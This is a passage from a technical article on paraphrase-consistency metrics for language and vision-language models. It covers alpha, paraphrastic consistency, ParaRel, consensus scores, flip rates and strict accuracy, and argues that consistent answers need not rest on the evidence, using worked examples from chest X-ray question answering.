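Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost all the answers are the same. If a model is asked about 100 chest X-rays in two wordings and answers "no" 199 times and "yes" once, the wordings agree on 99 of the 100 X-rays. Randomly shuffling the answers would also produce 99% agreement, so α is 0. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes the same problem with Fleiss' kappa, which can turn slightly negative while raters agree on nearly every item. If the model answers "no" every time, α is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

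A score of 0 is reasonable for a model that says "no" to everything, because its agreement shows no ability to tell one X-ray from another. But a model that correctly reads 99 healthy chest X-rays gets the same score. Choosing test cases with a good mix of correct answers avoids this problem. The correction also depends on the questions sharing a set of possible answers, as yes/no questions do. If every question has its own answers, random shuffling almost never produces a match, so the correction hardly changes the score.

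### Comparing right with wrong

Unlike the measures above, Srikanth and colleagues' *paraphrastic consistency*, or P_C, uses an answer key. It is the probability that a model's answers to two wordings of the same problem are either both right or both wrong.

Let θ be the model's accuracy within one paraphrase set, so θ is 0.6 if it gets three of five wordings right. For two wordings drawn at random from that set, the probability that both answers are right is θ², and the probability that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². With E for the average over all sets,

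P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Multiplying out the second square gives 1 − 2θ + θ². The sum in the brackets is therefore 1 − 2θ + 2θ², which equals 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), and so

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The term θ(1 − θ) has a meaning of its own. Score each answer R = 1 if it is right and R = 0 if it is wrong. Within one set, the variance of these scores is θ(1 − θ). It is zero if the model gets every wording right or every wording wrong, and largest if it gets half of them right. By the law of total variance, the variance over all answers to all questions is the average variance within the sets plus the variance between them:

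Var(R) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first part is due to wording, and the second is due to some questions being harder for the model than others. P_C is 1 minus twice the first part.

Model 1's four values of θ are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0. Its overall accuracy is 0.4, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Only the Norwegian sentence contributes to the wording part, which is 0.24/4 = 0.06, leaving 0.18 for the questions. Wording therefore accounts for a quarter of the variance. P_C is 0.88. Model 2's values are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. Its wording part is 0.08, a third of the same total, and its P_C is 0.84.

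A model's accuracy sets a minimum for P_C. The variance due to wording cannot exceed the total variance, which is A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A, so P_C is at least 1 − 2A(1 − A). This minimum is 0.50 for a model that is right half the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95% of the time. A P_C of 0.90 would therefore be impressive for the first model, but the second could not score that low. The proportion of variance due to wording is a better measure for comparing models with different accuracies. On one of the datasets, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P_C of 90.1%, so wording accounted for about 38% of the variance.

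The proportion can also be misleading. If a model gives the same answer to everything, θ is always 0 or 1, so none of the variance is due to wording. Srikanth and colleagues saw something similar when they trained RoBERTa on 5% or less of the available examples. It made the same prediction for every problem, so it was highly consistent but right only about half the time. With more examples, it became more accurate and less consistent as it began to make finer distinctions.

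The split into two parts also assumes that the model would give the same answer if the evaluator repeated a wording. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every run, whatever the wording. An evaluator who runs each wording once will see right and wrong answers mixed within sets of paraphrases and attribute the variation to the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore divides the variance into three parts, due to the question, the change to the prompt and the individual run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides it similarly, and requires that the prompts differ only in wording, with the same task, answer format and scoring. Estimating the variance between runs requires running each wording several times, which multiplies the computation needed.

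P_C depends only on whether each answer is right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Model 1 names three different languages for the Faroese sentence, all wrong, and gets a perfect score of 1. Srikanth and colleagues defined P_C for problems with two possible answers, where any two wrong answers are the same. They suggest that it can extend to any task marked right or wrong, but in many such tasks wrong answers can differ. Chatterjee and colleagues object to measures based on accuracy because such measures cannot distinguish a model that repeats one mistake from a model that makes a new mistake each time. The objection also applies to XParaCon, a score from *RoParQ* (2025) based on how much accuracy varies across wordings.

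P_C does not distinguish between different wrong answers, and whether this is a flaw depends on the use. P_C is the right measure for estimating how much of an exam score depends on the examiner's choice of words, since one wrong answer earns no more marks than another. But someone who asks a question twice and gets two different languages as answers has learned that the model is unreliable, and P_C does not show this if both answers are wrong.

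The two models now have a full set of scores.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.65 | 0.80 | Model 2 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.75 | 0.90 | Model 2 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.16 | Model 2 |
| Per-paraphrase flip rate (lower is better) | 31% | 50% | Model 1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 | 0.49 | Model 1 |
| P_C | 0.88 | 0.84 | Model 1 |

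Model 1 scores better on three measures, for different reasons. The flip rate depends on which wording is treated as the original, alpha gives less credit for agreement that comes from Model 2's preference for "Danish", and P_C does not penalize Model 1 for varying its wrong answers about Faroese. An evaluator who reports one of these scores should say which one, and publishing the grid of answers would let readers calculate the others.

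### ParaRel

ParaRel, a 2021 dataset of fill-in-the-blank facts, combined pairwise agreement with two measures of accuracy. Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could serve as databases of facts, so they tested whether models, like databases, give the same answer however the user phrases the query.

The researchers took pairs such as *Homeland* and Showtime, the channel that first aired it, from a large collection of facts matched to Wikipedia. The facts covered 38 relations, such as "was born in" or "is the capital of". For each relation, they began with one pattern from an earlier test and added correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection. They found more patterns by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both members of a pair, and wrote others themselves. This produced 328 patterns, between 2 and 20 per relation. Seven relations allow several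 correct answers (Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria), so the researchers measured consistency on the other 31.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Elazar and colleagues let them choose only from the answers that occur in the data for each relation, such as a list of places for "was born in". This made the task easier. They then calculated three figures for each relation and averaged them:

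- accuracy, using only the original pattern
- pairwise agreement over all patterns, right or wrong
- the share of facts that the model got right under every pattern, a form of *strict accuracy*.

BERT-large, one of the best models, had an accuracy of 48.1% and a pairwise agreement of 61.1%, and it got 29.5% of the facts right under every pattern. A test that used only the original pattern would have counted as correct many facts that the model got wrong when the wording changed. For example, it correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but for the same 17th-century Dutch statesman it answered Madagascar when the pattern used "native to" and Luxembourg under a third pattern. Agreement ranged from 92% for relations about capitals to 44% for those about owners. It was only 78.7% even between patterns that had the same vocabulary and sentence structure and differed only in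 something like tense or word order.

Later models did better, but accuracy improved more than agreement. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, tested Meta's LLaMA models on a corrected version of ParaRel. The largest had an accuracy of 75% and a pairwise agreement of 71%, and it got 43% of facts right under every pattern.

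They also found faults in the original data. For example, it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the same games console. They dropped one relation, official languages, because nearly a third of its entries were duplicates. Some of the patterns produced odd English ("died at Edinburgh"), which lowered agreement. The list of birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model could give two true answers that didn't match. ParaRel's figures therefore probably understate how consistent the models were, though these faults are too small to explain a pairwise agreement as low as 61%.

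Elazar and colleagues' baseline always guesses a relation's most common answer, so it scores 100% for consistency and gets the same facts right under every pattern. Its strict accuracy therefore equals its ordinary accuracy, 23.1%. Three of the seven models had lower strict accuracy than the baseline, including RoBERTa-large, which scored 22.5%.

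## Requiring every wording to agree

Under the *all-paraphrases criterion*, the strictest way to score consistency, a question passes only if the model gives the same answer to every wording in its set. The *any-flip rate* is the share of questions that fail. Unlike the per-paraphrase flip rate, it doesn't depend on which wording is the original, because if a set contains two different answers, at least one of them must differ from the answer to the original.

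*Strict accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording. A model that repeats one wrong answer throughout a set passes the all-paraphrases criterion but gains no strict accuracy. Such an answer is a *stable error*, so

share of questions that pass = strict accuracy + share of stable errors

The two invented models that named the language of four sentences show how strict accuracy differs from the any-flip rate. Each model gave the same answer under every wording for two of the four sentences, so both have an any-flip rate of 50%. Model 1 was always right about Swedish and always mistook Danish for Norwegian, so its strict accuracy is 25%. Model 2 was consistent only on the Norwegian and Faroese sentences, and it called both Danish, so its strict accuracy is zero.

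### The consensus score

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) put the intermediate steps between average accuracy and strict accuracy on one scale in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They took 40,504 questions, each about a different image, from VQA v2.0, a standard visual question answering dataset. Writers who knew the correct answer to each question reworded it three times without changing the answer. In a second round, annotators rejected about 1% of the rewordings, and writers replaced them. The resulting dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, has four wordings of each question.

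The *consensus score* CS(k) is the share of all possible groups of k wordings in which the model gets every wording right. If it gets c of the n wordings in a set right, then for that set

CS(k) = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "c choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from c. The evaluator then averages over all sets. With four wordings, a set can score as follows.

| Wordings answered correctly | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
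|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CS(1) is average accuracy and CS(4) is strict accuracy. Despite the consensus score's name, a model gets no credit for repeating a wrong answer across wordings. The standard for a correct answer is lenient, though, because Shah and colleagues accept any answer that earns partial credit under the dataset's usual marking.

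Every model tested did much worse as k rose. MUTAN, the weakest, scored 56.7%, 43.6%, 38.9% and 32.8% for k from 1 to 4. Pythia, whose ensemble version had won the 2018 VQA Challenge, scored 39.5% at k = 4.

MUTAN's four scores can't all be correct. If an evaluator draws the wordings of a set one at a time in random order, CS(k) − CS(k + 1) is the probability that the model gets the first k right and the next one wrong. A longer run of right answers before a mistake can't be more likely than a shorter one, so the drop between successive scores should never grow as k increases. MUTAN's drops are 13.1, 4.7 and 6.2 points, and the third is larger than the second. The error is probably small, since raising CS(2) by 1.5 points would reconcile the figures.

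A year later, *Contrast and Classify* (Kant, Moudgil and colleagues, 2020) reported a CS(4) of 54.0%, compared with 39.9% for BAN, the best of the 2019 models before any training for consistency. Ordinary accuracy on VQA v2.0 rose only from 66.0% to 67.0%. Most of the improvement in CS(4) came with a newer type of model, which scored 51.8% without any paraphrases in its training. Two models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy can therefore differ by 14 points when they have to answer every wording correctly.

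### How the number of rewordings drives the result

CS(4) has a fixed number of wordings, but most tests choose their own. Let K be the number of rewordings per question, not counting the original. Suppose each rewording has a 5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. A question survives all of them with probability 0.95^K, so

any-flip rate = 1 − 0.95^K

Now suppose that the same 5% of questions flip under every rewording and the others never do. The per-paraphrase flip rate is still 5%, but the any-flip rate no longer depends on K.

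| Rewordings (K) | Any-flip rate, independent flips | Any-flip rate, same questions always flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |

The any-flip rate can exceed the middle column. If no question flips more than once, the any-flip rate equals K times the per-paraphrase rate, so it is 25% for five rewordings.

MedGemma 4B's answer changes are close to independent across rewordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the model on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and its answer changed on 4.8% of original-and-rewording pairs. At least one rewording changed the answer for 12.4% of the questions with three rewordings, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. If each rewording changed the answer independently, these figures would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The comparison is rough because the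 three groups contain different questions, but when a question's answer changed, it seems to have changed on only one or two of the rewordings.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers far more models, 34 in all. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave the models the original and all five rewordings. On average, the models gave the same answer to every wording for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers for 1.6% to 4.8% of questions, and chose all four options for less than 1%.

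The share of questions with a single answer fell with each added wording. It could not have risen, because once a set contains two different answers, no further wording can make it unanimous. The researchers take the orderly fall as a sign that their rewordings are sound, and suggest that a rise might have revealed changes in meaning, but the share would fall or stay level even if the rewordings were nonsense. How quickly the fall slows down is more informative, because it shows whether the flips are concentrated in a few questions.

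The average of 70% to 85% also includes models whose answers hardly depend on the question. Four of the 34 have identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. A model that always chose the same option number would score like this and be perfectly consistent. Such models probably help explain why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (0.79).

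### How far strict accuracy can fall

Strict accuracy also depends on the number of wordings, and average accuracy sets limits on it. Let θ be the model's accuracy on one question over all the ways people might word it. If an evaluator draws n wordings at random, the model gets all of them right with probability θⁿ. Averaging over the questions gives

strict accuracy = E[θⁿ]

The average accuracy is A = E[θ]. Since θ lies between 0 and 1, θⁿ is never larger than θ, so strict accuracy cannot exceed A. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends upwards, as xⁿ does, the average of the curve's values is at least as large as its value at the average x. This means that E[θⁿ] is at least (E[θ])ⁿ, and so

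Aⁿ ≤ strict accuracy ≤ A

A model reaches the upper limit if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the lower limit if θ is the same for every question, so that its failures are spread evenly.

A model with an average accuracy of 90% can have a strict accuracy anywhere from 53% to 90% when tested on the original and five rewordings (n = 6). With 20 rewordings, the lower limit is 11%. Suppose the model always gets half of the questions right and has a probability θ of 0.8 of answering any wording of the others correctly. Its strict accuracy is 63% with five rewordings and 50% with 20. More rewordings cannot lower it below 50%, because they can only remove questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

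The lower limit assumes that the evaluator draws each wording independently, so strict accuracy on a small fixed set of wordings can fall slightly below it. For example, Model 2 averages 40% accuracy over five wordings, which puts the limit at about 1%, but its strict accuracy is zero.

MUTAN had an average accuracy of 56.7% over four wordings and a strict accuracy of 32.8%. Its strict accuracy would have been about 10% if every answer had the same independent chance of being correct, and about 57% if it had answered each question either correctly in all four wordings or incorrectly in all four. The actual figure is near the middle of that range, so its mistakes were partly concentrated on certain questions.

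### Right under any wording, right under all

Faghih and colleagues measured the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording and the share it answers correctly under every wording. They used random samples from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (1,129 factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions about common misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school maths problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder ones). They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1), two versions of Llama 3, and seven from the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen-3 families. The newest came out in April 2025, so the results are for models well behind today's.

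Average accuracy never changed by more than 7.3 points, because gains and losses cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording, and its most common result across the wordings was right for the same share. But the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Half of these differences came from the model losing a third of its correct answers and gaining about as many on other questions. The other half were switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

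The table shows the TruthfulQA results for some of the models.

| Model | Right, original wording | Right, average over rewordings | Right under at least one | Right under all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
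| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

The effect of wording is clear in the last two columns, which are 27 points apart for GPT-4.1 and 46 points apart for Qwen-3 4B, but hardly visible in the first two. Letting Qwen-3 32B reason before answering raised its strict accuracy by 26 points, although the two runs did not cover the same questions (275 with reasoning and 388 without).

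Faghih and colleagues observe that the gap is widest for middling models. This is partly arithmetic. By the same reasoning as for strict accuracy, the share of questions right under at least one of n wordings lies between A and 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ. When A is close to 0 or 1, both this share and strict accuracy must be close to A.

The researchers interpret a right answer under at least one wording as "latent knowledge", which the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer when it can write anything. This is convincing for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but much less so for one with few plausible answers. A model that knows nothing and guesses at random each time on yes/no questions will be right under at least one of eight wordings 99.6% of the time.

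Conflicting results also don't always include a right answer. Responses to the factual questions were labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the least consistent model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had more than one label in 47% of its sets. It got only 1.1% of the original questions right and 2.4% right under at least one rewording, so almost all of its conflicts were between answering wrongly and declining to answer. This is still inconsistent behaviour, but it doesn't mean the model knew the answer half the time.

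The published tables for the maths problems are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. It solved 96.5% of the problems under at least one rewording, so the higher figure would leave only 9.3% with mixed results. For a problem with mixed results, two randomly chosen wordings lead to one right and one wrong answer at most half the time. The average disagreement across all problems could therefore be no more than about 5% under that figure, but the researchers report 8%, which fits only the 70.0%. The same check on Qwen-3 0.6B supports a strict accuracy of 22.2% and mixed results on 65% of the problems, which is more than the 47% that the researchers give as the maximum for any model.

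### One bad rewording is enough

GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 70.0% under every rewording. Faulty rewordings may account for some of that 24-point drop. If even one rewording changes the problem, a model can solve the changed problem correctly and still fail the whole set.

Suppose 8% of rewordings are not truly equivalent to the original, and they are spread evenly. The share of sets with at least one bad rewording among five is

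1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%

If each rewording independently has an 8% chance of being bad, a set of 20 has an 81% chance of containing at least one bad rewording. Faghih and colleagues' human raters disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, and each problem had 8.44 rewordings on average. At that rate, about half of the sets would contain a bad rewording. The share would be lower if bad rewordings cluster in awkward problems, as they probably do, and not all bad rewordings change the correct answer.

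The results suggest that quite a few of the rewordings changed the problem, for example by dropping a number or a condition. Every model's average accuracy on GSM8K was lower for the rewordings than for the original problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and the much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B lost 4.4. If the models' fragility were the main cause, the weakest should have lost much more than the strongest, whereas a missing number or condition lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. The models may have seen the original problems in training, which would also lower their accuracy on new wordings. However, GPT-4.1's most common result across the wordings was right almost as often as its result for the original, so its failures must have been confined to a minority of the wordings in each set.

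The stricter set of rewordings, which GPT-5 also approved, had about 97.7% agreement with the human raters and 7.30 rewordings per problem. By the same calculation, about 16% of sets would still contain a bad one. The researchers report that the gap between the best and worst cases remained substantial, so bad rewordings don't explain all of it. But for a model that fails only a few percent of problems, 16% is too high to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

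### Several flip rates for one model

Using a different definition and sample can change the score as much as using a different model. Two papers by Sadanandan and Behzadan report these four flip rates for MedGemma 4B on MIMIC-CXR.

| Flip rate | Share of what | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | Pairs | Those with three to five rewordings |
| 6.7% | Pairs | The final PSF-Med benchmark |
| 18.2% | Questions | 2,499 that ask whether a finding is present |
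| 42.9% | Questions | 98 that ask whether a finding is present, with five rewordings each |

The 18.2% needs some detective work. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe it as the flip rate from their main results, restricted to questions about whether a finding is present. But the label on the main results says that they are per-paraphrase rates, and the final benchmark has only 956 such questions from MIMIC-CXR. The figure is therefore probably an any-flip rate from a larger set of questions. (It happens to match the any-flip rate for questions with five rewordings.)

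Counting questions instead of pairs explains much of the gap between 6.7% and 42.9%, but not all of it. With five rewordings, a per-paraphrase rate of 6.7% can produce an any-flip rate of at most 33.5%. The rest must come from the choice of questions, the method or chance. Chance is a possible cause because a sample of 98 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, the source of that sample, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly, so they keep the hesitant replies that PSF-Med excludes. Their rewordings also include negation patterns, the type that changes answers most often.

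A fair comparison of two models' flip rates therefore needs the same definition, the same number of rewordings and preferably the same questions.

### Repeating the identical prompt

Requiring every paraphrase to agree also magnifies random variation unrelated to wording. If repeating an identical prompt changes the answer 2% of the time, the answer will change at least once on about 10% of the questions with five repeats, and on 33% with 20 repeats.

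A simple control separates this variation from the effect of the wording:

1. Ask the original question once and record the answer.
2. Ask each of the K rewordings once, and count the questions on which any answer differs from the recorded one.
3. Ask the original question K more times, with the same settings, and count in the same way.

The difference between the two counts estimates the effect of the wording. If the any-flip rate is 23% with rewordings and 10% with repeats, the wording adds about 13 points. The number of repeats has to match the number of rewordings. With a single repeat, the estimate of random variation would have been only 2%, and the estimated effect of the wording would have been 21 points.

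Barrie and colleagues used this kind of control when they repeated unchanged prompts. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding instead. This is reasonable for the Llama and Qwen models, which they ran on their own hardware. It is less safe for the OpenAI models, which they accessed over the internet. As Lin warned, deterministic decoding does not guarantee identical outputs in that setting.

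Another option is to ask every wording several times and compare the most common answers. This removes much of the noise, but it takes several times as many queries and measures the model with voting, which may not be how people use it. Voting also doesn't guarantee consistency. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason step by step five times and take a majority vote, and consistency across wordings fell by about 7%. They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it's unclear which caused the drop.

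### When strictness is worth it

Sadanandan and Behzadan adopt the all-paraphrases criterion in *Consistent but Dangerous* because they think clinical use requires reliability across all reasonable phrasings, "not just most". That is understandable, but the any-flip rate doesn't measure the risk a doctor faces when asking a question once. The chance that the doctor gets a wrong answer is one minus the average accuracy. The chance that a colleague who words the question differently gets a different answer is the pairwise disagreement. If each of 20 rewordings has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the model fails the strict test on 64% of questions, but a doctor who uses one rewording sees a changed answer one time in 20.

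The any-flip rate instead measures how often at least one of the tested wordings changes the answer. This matters when someone can try several wordings and keep the answer they prefer. A doctor who already suspects a pneumothorax might rephrase the question until the model's answer matches. It also matters when many people ask about the same patient, because the more people ask, the more likely it is that two of them get conflicting answers.

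Requiring every wording to agree is also useful for checking individual cases. A hospital could put each question to the model in five wordings and send the X-ray to a radiologist whenever the answers disagree. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time, so it makes sense to act on a single disagreement. The check would miss any error that the model repeats in all five wordings.

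The any-flip rate is a flawed score for comparing models because it gets worse as an evaluator tries more wordings, so a developer can improve the figure by trying fewer. It also treats a question with one flip in 20 rewordings the same as a question with ten.

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict rule. It puts each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions into four formats (multiple choice, true/false, fill in the blank and open-ended), with three wordings per format. A model solves a format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right, and it passes the question if it solves all four formats. A model that independently gets each wording right 90% of the time would pass 89% of questions under this rule, but only 28% if it had to get all 12 wordings right.

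Even with the more lenient rule, GLM4-9B passed only 12% of the questions before any extra training. But changing the format alters a question more than rewording does, because answer options give hints that an open-ended question does not. Liu and colleagues divide the share of questions solved in all four formats by the share solved in at least one, so that questions the model can't solve in any format don't count against its robustness. Guessing can inflate the second share, since a model that answers true/false items at random will get about half of them right.

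The consensus score suggests a better way to handle sets of different sizes. An evaluator can fix k at, say, three, take every group of three wordings from each set, and report the share of groups in which all the answers are the same. The test is then equally strict for questions with four rewordings and questions with 20, and adding wordings makes the estimate more precise without making the model look worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan could have used this for PSF-Med, where the number of rewordings varies by question. They do recommend the pairwise rate as a complement to the any-flip rate, since the pairwise rate describes sensitivity to a single rewording and the any-flip rate describes reliability across all wordings of a question.

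The most informative report lists how many questions had no flips, one flip, two flips and so on, along with the number of rewordings for each question. Readers can then calculate the per-paraphrase rate and the any-flip rate, and see whether the failures are concentrated in a few questions or spread over many. If the report also lists how many wordings of each question the model got right, readers can calculate average and strict accuracy.

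## Why a stable answer need not rest on the evidence

Every consistency score compares a model's answers with one another. An evaluator who wants to conclude that the model reads its evidence needs a further argument, which usually goes unstated:

1. A model that reads the X-ray gives the same answer to every wording of a question.
2. This model gives the same answer to every wording.
3. Therefore this model reads the X-ray.

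The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. A child with a fever doesn't necessarily have measles, even though measles causes fever. The first premise supports only the inference that a model whose answers change with the wording isn't reading the X-ray properly. Faghih and colleagues call consistency a "fundamental requirement" for reliable deployment, and a model can meet that requirement without being reliable.

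Asking a question in more wordings doesn't show whether the model used the X-ray, because the X-ray stays the same throughout a paraphrase test. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision-language models that answer as if they had seen an image, notes that an output alone cannot show whether the model used the image. The same limitation applies to the output from each rewording.

### What a consistent result is worth as evidence

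A fever doesn't prove measles, but it makes measles more likely, because fever is more common in children who have it. Consistency would support the use of evidence in the same way if models that use the evidence were consistent more often than models that take shortcuts. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(uses evidence | consistent) = P(consistent | uses evidence) × P(uses evidence) / P(consistent)

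Suppose that half of all models use the evidence, that these are consistent 60% of the time, and that shortcut-users are consistent 95% of the time. Then

0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 39%

The consistent result lowered the probability that the model uses the evidence from 50% to 39%. An inconsistent result would have raised it to 89%. If models that use shortcuts were consistent only 30% of the time, a consistent result would raise the probability from 50% to 67%.

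Models that rely on shortcuts are plausibly more consistent under paraphrase than models that use the image. Reading an X-ray involves finding a faint line, deciding what it is and matching it to the question. Rewording the question can disrupt any of these steps, but it doesn't affect a model that always answers "no".

Sadanandan and Behzadan recorded whether each answer was the same under every wording and whether it changed when they removed the image. Their counts allow a rough check of whether consistent answers are more likely to depend on the image. For MedGemma 4B on 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, 31 of the 44 answers that depended on the image were consistent (70%), compared with 25 of the other 54 (46%), so a consistent answer was more likely than average to depend on the image. After extra training to reduce flips, the figures were 21 of 34 (62%) and 57 of 64 (89%), so a consistent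 answer was now less likely than average to depend on the image. The latter was true in eight of their ten combinations of model and dataset.

Some of those eight are based on very few cases, and shortcuts may not explain all of the pattern. When a model is almost undecided between "yes" and "no", its answer changes easily, whether someone rewords the question or removes the image. This alone would make inconsistent answers look dependent on the image. But the counts show that the direction of the effect can differ between versions of the same model, so nobody can assume it in advance.

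### Five ways to be stable without the evidence

The simplest way for a model to be consistent without using the evidence is to give the same answer to everything, as ParaRel's baseline does. Language models can show a milder form of this behavior. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Such a model could score perfectly on paraphrases of either statement, and the problem appears only when the test also includes the opposite statement.

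A model can also answer according to the base rate, which is how often each finding occurs. Suppose three findings are present in 5%, 30% and 90% of X-rays. A model that answers "no", "no" and "yes" is right 85% of the time without looking at any image. Its answers never flip when a question is reworded, because the question is still about the same finding. A model that always answered "yes" would be right on 81% of the questions that Sadanandan and Behzadan used from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays.

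Other shortcuts use cues in the question. "How large is the effusion?" implies that there is one, and so does any faithful rewording. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can learn from cues alone. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned the patterns of this particular benchmark, so it would probably do much worse on questions from a real clinic.

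Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models on six benchmarks without any such training. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with images and 42% without keeps 70% of its accuracy, but only 49% of its advantage over random guessing. Paraphrasing would remove some of the cues, such as a phrase that the question writers used only when the answer was "yes", but would leave those in what a question presupposes.

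A model may also give a stable answer because it has memorised it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a bird a third leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time counted perfectly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right only 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual number. Each count was requested in two neutral wordings, so the models must have given the usual number in response to both wordings in at least 51% of cases (2 × 75.70% − 100%).

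The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so a model still has to recognise the bird in the picture before it can recall that birds have two legs. Removing the picture might well change the answer, even though the model had never counted the legs. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the familiar surroundings helped to trigger the memorised answer.

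A model that recalls a sentence word for word should be more consistent on the original than on its paraphrases. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested for this and found the same patterns of consistency for sentences from the training data as for unseen ones, which it took as evidence against memorisation. But the test can only rule out memory of the exact wording, because a model that has learned a fact from thousands of differently worded sentences will repeat it whatever the wording.

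A model may also have learned something false, such as the popular myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. It may repeat the myth however the user asks, even when the user supplies an article that refutes it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning.

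One popular way to detect errors treats disagreement among a model's sampled answers as a warning. Tan and colleagues tested it on self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that stay the same across samples. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores are almost guaranteed because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their agreement, but the result shows that a consistency check misses errors that a model repeats. They did not reword the questions, so paraphrasing might have changed some of these answers. They suggest that misconceptions in the training data may be a cause, but did not test this.

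### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, put the argument in mathematical form. They study language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Changing the format of the claim should not affect the verdict. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" should. They measure two probabilities:

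S = P(the verdict stays the same after a change that should not matter)

R = P(the verdict changes after a change that should matter)

Consistency under paraphrase is a form of invariance. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives a reason to measure sensitivity as well, because it adopts the theory that a measure is valid only if changes in the attribute it is meant to measure cause changes in the score.

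Chen and colleagues prove that S and R are independent, meaning that for any pair of values between 0 and 1, some judge has those values of S and R. Four toy models that answer "Is there a pneumothorax?" illustrate the proof. The evaluator measures S by rewording the question, and R by keeping the original wording and replacing an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax with one that doesn't.

| S | R | Model |
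|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reads the X-ray correctly under every wording. |
| 1 | 0 | Always says "no". |
| 0 | 1 | Reads the X-ray correctly under the original wording and gives the opposite answer under any other. |
| 0 | 0 | Says "no" to the original wording and "yes" to any other, whatever the X-ray shows. |

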